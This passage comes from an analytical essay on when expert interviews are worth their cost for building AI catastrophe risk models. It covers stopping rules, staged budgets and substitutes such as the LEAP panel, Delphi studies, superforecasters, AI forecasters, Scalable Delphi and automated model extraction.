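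Bates's point about cheap measures also has a limit, because a funder who can't pay for everything has to rank the measures. Knowing the total risk doesn't help with the ranking if a higher total makes every measure more valuable by the same factor. Knowing the structure can help, because it determines which measures block which routes. In the invented interview about testing and races between companies, the testing rule was better under one diagram and preventing the race was better under the other. If the two diagrams are equally likely to be right, the best single choice is the testing rule, which leaves an average risk of 2.4%. A government that knew which diagram was right could reduce the average to 1.9%. For a disaster that kills more than a thousand people, that reduction means at least five fewer expected deaths. Learning that the total risk was twice as high, with everything scaled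 up equally, would not have changed the choice.

This is the more realistic benefit for most people who might commission interviews, because many of them have to choose between safety measures and few control trillions of dollars.

### When further interviews stop adding ideas

Qualitative researchers use "saturation" to mean the point at which new interviews stop producing new themes. In a 2006 study of 60 interviews with women in two West African countries, Greg Guest, Arwen Bunce and Laura Johnson reached saturation within the first twelve interviews. The basic elements of the main themes were present after six.

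Budgeting for twelve interviews may be too few for a risk model. The interviewees behind that figure had a lot in common, and the researchers wanted the main themes, while a risk modeller also wants the unusual ones. The table shows the chance of hearing an idea at least once if the analyst picks interviewees at random.

| Share of experts who would mention the idea | 6 interviews | 12 interviews | 20 interviews | 40 interviews |
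|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 88% | 99% |
| 3% | 17% | 31% | 46% | 70% |

Twelve interviews will find nearly all the common ideas but miss most of the rare ones. Finding those by doing more interviews is expensive, since going from 20 to 40 adds $32,000 even without collecting probabilities. It is cheaper to choose interviewees who are likely to disagree. An idea that 3% of all AI experts hold may be common among economists who study automation or engineers who run data centres, so three interviews with the right group could be more likely to find it than twenty with the usual one. Hearing nothing new from a group of colleagues therefore shows only that the analyst has heard that group's ideas.

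An analyst can estimate how many new ideas the next interview will add by dividing the number of ideas that exactly one interviewee has mentioned by the number of interviews so far. If six ideas have come up only once in twelve interviews, the next interview should produce about half a new idea on average. The more ideas that only one person has mentioned, the more the analyst has probably yet to hear. I. J. Good published the underlying idea in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The estimate assumes that the next interviewee is of the same kind as the earlier ones and that the analyst uses one label for the same idea throughout.

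Most new ideas won't be useful. Some will already be in the literature, and others will add a box to the diagram without changing any choice. The analyst should stop when

(u / n) × s × v < c

where u is the number of ideas heard from only one person, n is the number of interviews, s is the share of new ideas that would change the decision, v is what such a change is worth, and c is the cost of another interview. With six single mentions in twelve interviews, a 5% share and a value of $50,000, the next interview is worth $1,250. That is less than its $1,600 cost, so the analyst should stop. If a changed decision were worth $100,000, the interview would be worth $2,500 and the analyst should carry on. The share s is a guess at first, but after a dozen interviews the analyst can count how many of the ideas so far changed anything.

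An analyst using interviews to choose between two known structures has a different reason to stop, because extra interviews add little when experts' errors are correlated. In the funder's choice between A and B, consulting one expert who is right 65% of the time adds only 0.09. The majority view of three such experts, if they are independent, is right about 72% of the time and adds 0.54. But in the earlier example of correlated errors, 21 experts were only as informative as three independent ones, so an analyst could have learned about as much from three well-chosen people who hadn't read the same reports.

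### Paying in stages

EPA often handles uncertainty in tiers, starting with a simple description and adding more elaborate analysis only when that is likely to improve the decision. The same approach suits interviews, because the most expensive work comes last. The stages below divide the $87,900 budget, which excludes the allowance for delays.

| Stage | Work | Cost | Reason to stop afterwards |
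|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work | Draw the published structures and see which changes alter the choice | $8,000 | The same option wins under every credible structure |
| Trial | Write and test the questions, then interview six people who are likely to disagree | $14,500 | Nothing they add could change the choice |
| Search | Up to 14 more interviews, a few at a time, from groups not yet heard | Up to $22,400 | Another interview would cost more than it is worth |
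| Modelling | Build the rival models, collect probabilities, write up and get a review | $43,000 | |

The most important point at which to consider stopping is after the desk work. An analyst can add an invented route, a common cause or a different order of events to a published model in an afternoon, as Bates did with a spreadsheet. If no plausible change affects the choice, there is little reason to hold the interviews, except that they might turn up something unexpected. If a change does affect the choice, the analyst knows to ask the experts about it.

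If a project has a 40% chance of stopping after the desk work and, if it continues, a 50% chance of stopping after the trial, the expected cost falls from $87,900 to about $36,000. However, a project will sometimes stop just before the interview that would have mattered. To reduce that risk, the analyst can interview two more people from outside the groups already covered before stopping at the search stage, even if the interviews aren't worthwhile according to the formula. The formula's estimate of new ideas is based only on the people already interviewed, so it can't show what anyone else would add.

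The modelling stage costs nearly half the total, and this cost can also be reduced. The $18,000 for probabilities pays for all 20 experts to answer a full set of questions. If only four of the model's numbers could change the decision, the analyst can ask the experts about those four and test the rest with rough high and low values. Each session would be shorter, so experts who have already given an hour might be more willing to take part.

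## When will a survey, a forecasting panel or a language model do instead?

An analyst who needs only a few numbers may find existing expert estimates for some of them and get the rest from a forecaster or a language model. It is harder to find events missing from the model this way, because most substitutes for interviews start from a structure that already exists. The person who writes a survey, for example, has to decide what to ask before anyone can answer.

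### Reading the critics and changing the model

The cheapest substitute is to read what others have published and test the model against their objections. This took two weeks and cost $8,000 in the budget for twenty interviews. The literature around Carlsmith's report contains plenty of objections to try, including Soares's about accidental deployment, Bates's about a race and Hadfield's about a collapse of trust.

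The analyst can also work out when an event missing from the diagram would change which policy looks better. In the revised diagram from the invented interview, the chance of disaster was 2.8% if companies always finished their tests and 1.8% if there was no close race. A missing route to disaster that neither policy affects would add about the same risk to both figures, so preventing the race would still look better. The testing rule would look better only if the missing route added about one percentage point or more, and the rule blocked it while preventing the race did not. The case for interviews is weaker if the analyst can't think of a plausible route like this or find one in the literature, but an analyst who does find one has a precise question for an expert.

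This exercise only covers changes that somebody has thought of. Published criticism also gathers around the few complete models that exist.

### A standing panel of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the largest continuing source of expert forecasts about AI. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and plans monthly surveys until 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The largest group of experts is the 119 who work on AI policy, and the others include computer scientists, economists and people who work in the AI industry. The experts explain their forecasts in writing.

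In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Respondents gave separate answers for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the experts' median estimate of the chance of such an AI-related catastrophe.

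| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A modeller can use this as an estimate of how strongly rapid progress is linked to an AI catastrophe. The risk by 2050 and by 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, and the risk by 2030 is about twelve times as high. If the risk with moderate progress is somewhere in between, the overall risk by 2100 should be roughly between 2% and 10%, however likely the analyst thinks each pace is. With rapid progress, the median expert also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI, compared with about 30% with slow progress.

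The forecasts don't show how rapid progress leads to catastrophe, but the written reasons give some idea. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Without interviewing anyone, an analyst could use these reasons to add two events to a model, a warning disaster and a strong government response. But the experts' answers would not show how likely the response is once the disaster has happened, and an analyst reading them afterwards can't ask the experts.

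A survey can also look for events directly. The LEAP team asked panellists to list, in their own words, things such as the cognitive limitations of AI, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next survey. This works like a slow interview with hundreds of people. But keeping only the most common answers discards the rare ones, which a risk modeller often wants. In a reply to readers, a team member also said that the institute tends to study risk in separate projects, where it can recruit people who know the particular risk model well.

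Questions with fixed wording can miss events that matter to the model. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the company had already released the models. A modeller who wants to know whether governments will step in would probably count both kinds of restriction. *LLMs as professional forecasters* (2025) describes a similar problem with economic surveys, whose organisers cannot easily change a question once they have designed it. An earlier LEAP question about the pace of progress caused the dispute over what its percentages meant.

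The panel's big advantage over a round of interviews is that the Forecasting Research Institute can ask the same people again. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters repeated a forecast they had made nine months earlier, about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. On a ten-level scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A change in who answered can't explain the rise, because the same people answered both times. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, so an estimate of this kind less than a year old is probably still usable.

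### Twenty-four risks without a total

A larger group of experts doesn't necessarily reveal more structure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance. Assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, they put only five above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power. They put all 24 risks above 5%.

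It is tempting to add these up. If the risks were independent, 18 of them had a 10% chance and the other six had 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 89%

But the risks overlap. If a company under competitive pressure released a dangerous system that somebody then used in a cyberattack, experts could count that one disaster under three headings. If every catastrophe counted under every heading, the total could be little more than the largest single figure. The study didn't ask how the risks depend on one another, so its ratings are consistent with any total in this range.

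LEAP's answers suggest that the overlap is large, or that the two groups were thinking of different kinds of harm. LEAP's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. That death threshold is much lower than the Delphi study's. The Delphi study also covered gradual harms, such as inequality and unemployment, which LEAP's experts may not have thought of as events.

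The mitigation results have the same problem. The fall from 18 risks to five shows that experts think pragmatic efforts would help a great deal, but the study treats these efforts as a single package. A government choosing between a testing rule and a limit on competition would need to know which part of the package reduces which risk. The study is more useful for deciding which dangers to model first, because the same experts rated all 24 on the same scale.

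### Finding the link that experts disagree about

A well-designed survey can show which part of a model experts disagree about. Suppose two experts give the answers below (the numbers are invented).

| | Chance of rapid progress | Catastrophe if rapid | Catastrophe if not | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | 20% | 2% | 9.2% |
| Ben | 20% | 2% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Ben, with Anna's view of progress | 40% | 2% | 1% | 1.4% |
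| Ben, with Anna's view of the danger | 20% | 20% | 2% | 5.6% |

Ben's risk estimate would hardly change if Anna persuaded him that progress will be fast, but it would more than quadruple if she persuaded him that rapid progress is dangerous. An interviewer with one hour should therefore spend it on what happens after rapid progress. A survey of overall risk estimates alone could not have shown which of these beliefs matters more to Ben's estimate.

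*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used questions of this kind to study disagreement about the economy. Its respondents included 69 economists, who gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, with an average of 14% for the rapid scenario. They also forecast annual American economic growth in 2030, overall and for each scenario. The median forecast was 2.5% overall, 2.0% with slow progress and 3.3% with rapid progress.

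To measure uncertainty, the researchers asked for low, middle and high forecasts, both overall and for the rapid scenario, and fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers. From these, they worked out what each economist's answers implied about the other two scenarios combined. They dropped inconsistent sets of answers, which were more than a tenth of the total for some questions. They then divided the total variance, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are, into four parts. For growth in 2030, the shares were as follows.

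| Source of the spread | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| What happens within a given AI scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which AI scenario happens | 4.9% | 0.3% |

In the right-hand column, economists' disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to growth accounts for 16.1% of the spread, and their disagreement about how fast AI will progress accounts for only 0.3%. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that disputes about AI's economic effects are mainly disputes about AI. The figures in the left-hand column are larger still, because most of the spread comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounts for more of the spread, 39.7%.

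The same may not hold for catastrophe. The 0.3% is so low partly because economists expect fairly similar growth in every scenario, so it hardly matters how likely they think each one is. LEAP's experts, by contrast, think rapid progress would multiply the risk of an AI catastrophe by five, so disagreement about the pace of progress could matter more. An analyst would have to run the same calculation on forecasts of catastrophe to find out.

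Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios are also ambiguous, because each combines progress in mental tasks, such as research and coding, with progress in robotics. If one economist imagines advanced software but clumsy robots and another imagines advances in both, the calculation treats their different forecasts as a disagreement about economics. They think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by imagining faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics.

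Most importantly for a modeller, the researchers chose the division into AI progress and economic effects before anyone answered, so the calculation can show which of these two links is more disputed but not whether the model needs a third. The written reasons also help with this, because economists who agreed about AI's progress differed over how quickly businesses would adopt it, whether new jobs would replace old ones and how governments would respond. Each of these could become a separate event in the model. A survey followed by a few interviews about the most disputed link might reveal most of what a long series of interviews would.

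### Superforecasters

An analyst who already has clear questions could give them to people with a record of accurate forecasts. The best evidence on how such forecasters compare with experts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

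Despite that overall result, an analyst who in 2022 used superforecasters instead of experts for questions about AI capabilities would have got worse answers.

The gap has since narrowed and in places reversed. By 2026, LEAP's median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Superforecasters also put the chance of a major AI-driven harm by 2050 at 70%, against the experts' 62%. But both groups still seem to underestimate the pace of AI progress, and replacing experts with superforecasters won't correct an error they share. In spring 2026, both groups expected the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. By 8 May, before the survey had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes.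 A few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* had also found that AI test results outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

Superforecasters are therefore a reasonable choice for the early steps of a model, such as whether a company will release a certain kind of system by 2028. Nobody, including superforecasters, has a comparable record for the final steps. Superforecasters can occasionally improve the model's structure too. In McCaslin and colleagues' study, the superforecasters' unexpected answers about aligned AGI showed that the model needed a separate event for whether AGI exists at all.

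### AI forecasters

Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Alexander writes that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. Other recent evidence mostly agrees. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI forecasters' results on ForecastBench, a standard test, have become statistically indistinguishable from those of skilled humans.

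*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with the ten best AI forecasters in a tournament. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935), whereas a year earlier they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual AI. The quality of the AI forecasters mattered more than their number, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

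These results come from questions that are answered soon after they are asked. A risk model mostly needs conditional probabilities, and Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the skills that AI forecasters have yet to prove. Conditional forecasts are also slow to test. If each question assumes an event with a 5% chance, a researcher needs 200 questions to be able to score about ten. Until such tests exist, analysts can safely use AI forecasters for the unconditional parts of a model and should check their conditional answers for contradictions, as they would a human expert's.

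### Scalable Delphi

Some numbers in a risk model can never be checked against an observed value, such as the average chance that a certain kind of cyberattack succeeds. Lorenz and Fritz designed Scalable Delphi to estimate these numbers by replacing the human panel in a Delphi study with language models. In their cybersecurity tests, a single language model plays five experts, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert receives the same evidence and gives an estimate with a range, and another copy of the model acts as coordinator between rounds.

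The real targets can't be observed, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the method on similar, observable quantities. They took three benchmarks that measure how often AI systems succeed at cybersecurity tasks, hid one published success rate at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. The panel answered only once in this test, without feedback.

| | Result for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 |
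|---|---|
| Correlation with the true success rates (1 is perfect) | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Average error | 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points |
| Average error from simply guessing the mean | 12.3 to 20.0 percentage points |
| How often the true value was inside the stated range | 39% to 80% |

The estimates were good, but the ranges around them were too narrow to trust. Two cheaper open models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well, so the method doesn't depend on the most advanced systems. When the researchers removed the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, most of the accuracy disappeared, and on two benchmarks the correlation became negative. The panel was therefore using prior knowledge of the systems, not just patterns in the figures. On one benchmark, its largest error came when the hidden system was better than all the systems the panel was shown, so large errors are also a risk when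 estimating the effects of AI more capable than any that exists.

Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to repeat three studies of human experts. In one, about how much AI would help people to write malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the language models came close to the human medians for probabilities but not for open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers. Estimates for distant dates also diverged. The language models predicted that ice-sheet melting under high warming would raise sea level by about 65 millimetres by 2050, compared with the human experts' 120, and the two models' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. A model of AI catastrophe contains many open-ended quantities and many estimates for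 distant dates.

In the ransomware study, one disagreement between the simulated and human experts came from a misread question. The question was about the average payment when a victim pays. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment among them is $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's answers were then within 6% of the human median. A human panel can misread a question in the same way, but few projects can afford to bring the panel back.

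GPT-5.1's estimates fell by 11% to 28% when it was also given ice-sheet measurements from after the original study. An analyst could use language models to re-estimate the numbers in a risk model every month as new evidence comes in, and save human experts for the numbers that change most or that the language models disagree about.

Analysts should not count the five simulated experts as five independent opinions. In the ransomware study, first answers from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by only 0.5 after feedback. Answers from the same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points after feedback. An analyst who wants a realistic spread should use several different models and look at the answers each gives before it is shown the others'.

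Scalable Delphi estimates the numbers in a risk model whose structure is already fixed. If the model's diagram leaves out any path through a collapse of trust, the panel will not estimate one, however many times the analyst runs it.

### Extracting a model from a text

Language models can also draw the diagram. AMTAIR automates the work that the MTAIR team did by hand. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) describes two main stages. First, a language model extracts the claims in a text and records in a simple notation which ones support which. The software turns these into a list of questions about probabilities. In the second stage, the language model supplies the probabilities, which complete a Bayesian network that a reader can explore on screen. An analyst can correct the arrows between claims before the model supplies any probabilities.

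Meyer used Carlsmith's report as a main example. The report suits the method unusually well because it has numbered steps with a percentage for each, and researchers had already diagrammed its structure by hand. Most writing about AI risk is less orderly, and speakers on the podcast that Koçak and colleagues studied often left premises unstated. A language model can guess a missing premise, but the speaker may not hold it. Two careful human readers might also draw different diagrams from the same essay, so it is hard to define a perfect extraction.

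Automated extraction could still make interviews much better. Before an interview, the software could diagram everything the expert has published and list the links it had to guess. The analyst could then start by asking about those links, instead of spending twenty minutes on views the expert has already put in writing.

### Can a machine find what nobody has written down?

A language model might suggest an event that appears in no published risk model, because a system trained on most of the literature is well placed to connect facts that nobody has yet combined. De Neufville used to doubt that language models could produce insights near the edge of human knowledge, but changed his mind when they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. However, nobody can check a proposed route to catastrophe the way a mathematician can check a proof. An analyst who asks several language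 models for missing routes may get dozens, and will still need some way to tell which are realistic.

Other missing structure depends on things only a few people have seen, such as how a company decided to release a system despite a worrying test result. If nobody has recorded this, reading and reasoning won't recover it, so somebody has to ask a person who was there.

A language model could conduct the interview. AI already helps run expert panels. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a Real-Time AI Delphi, developed by Calleo and Pilla, in which generative AI helps experts reach consensus. It is meant to shorten studies and keep experts from dropping out. Interviewing experts about the structure of a risk model is harder, because the language model has to notice what an expert has left out and choose the right follow-up question.

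In the budget for twenty interviews, the analyst spends 160 hours preparing for them, holding them, writing notes and drawing diagrams. If a language model did all of this perfectly, it would save $16,000, or 18% of the total. The saving on each additional interview would matter more. With a language model, an interview about structure alone would cost about $800 instead of $1,600, mostly for the expert's time, the invitation and the final check of the diagram. In the earlier example of when to stop, the next interview was worth $1,250, so it would be worth holding at $800 but not at $1,600.

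The saving from using an AI interviewer disappears if experts refuse to talk to it or tell it less than they would tell a person. Someone who would describe a near miss to a trusted colleague may not want to type it into a system run by an AI company. Others may be more open when no person is listening. Researchers could test an AI interviewer's skill by having volunteers learn a diagram that includes one unusual event, then counting how often human and AI interviewers draw out that event. This would measure how well the interviewer asks questions, but not whether real experts would be candid with it.

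The table compares the substitutes with interviews by a human analyst. The dollar figures for analysts and interviews come from the invented budget.

| Method | What it can reveal about structure | What it can reveal about numbers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading critics and changing the model | Published objections, and whatever the analyst thinks of | Which numbers affect the decision | About $8,000 |
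| LEAP's published forecasts | The strength of a few links, with hints of others in the written reasons | Current expert opinion, including some conditional forecasts | Free to read |
| A new Delphi survey | Little beyond the list of risks it starts with | Group estimates on a common scale | Three to four months for an ordinary study |
| Superforecasters | Events whose definitions are unclear | Good near-term estimates, with no record on distant risks | Thousands of dollars and several weeks |
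| AI forecasters | Possible missing routes, which someone must then judge | About as good as top humans on ordinary questions, but unproven on conditional ones | Low |
| Scalable Delphi | Nothing beyond the given diagram | Good estimates where similar data exist, with ranges that are too narrow | Low, and easy to repeat |
| Automated extraction | Links that a text states or implies | Mostly the text's own estimates | Low, plus time to check the diagram |
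| Interviews by AI | Unpublished events and links, if experts are candid and the AI asks well | The expert's own estimates | About $800 per interview on structure |
| Interviews by a person | Unpublished events and links, with follow-up questions | The expert's own estimates | About $1,600 per interview on structure, or $2,500 with probabilities |
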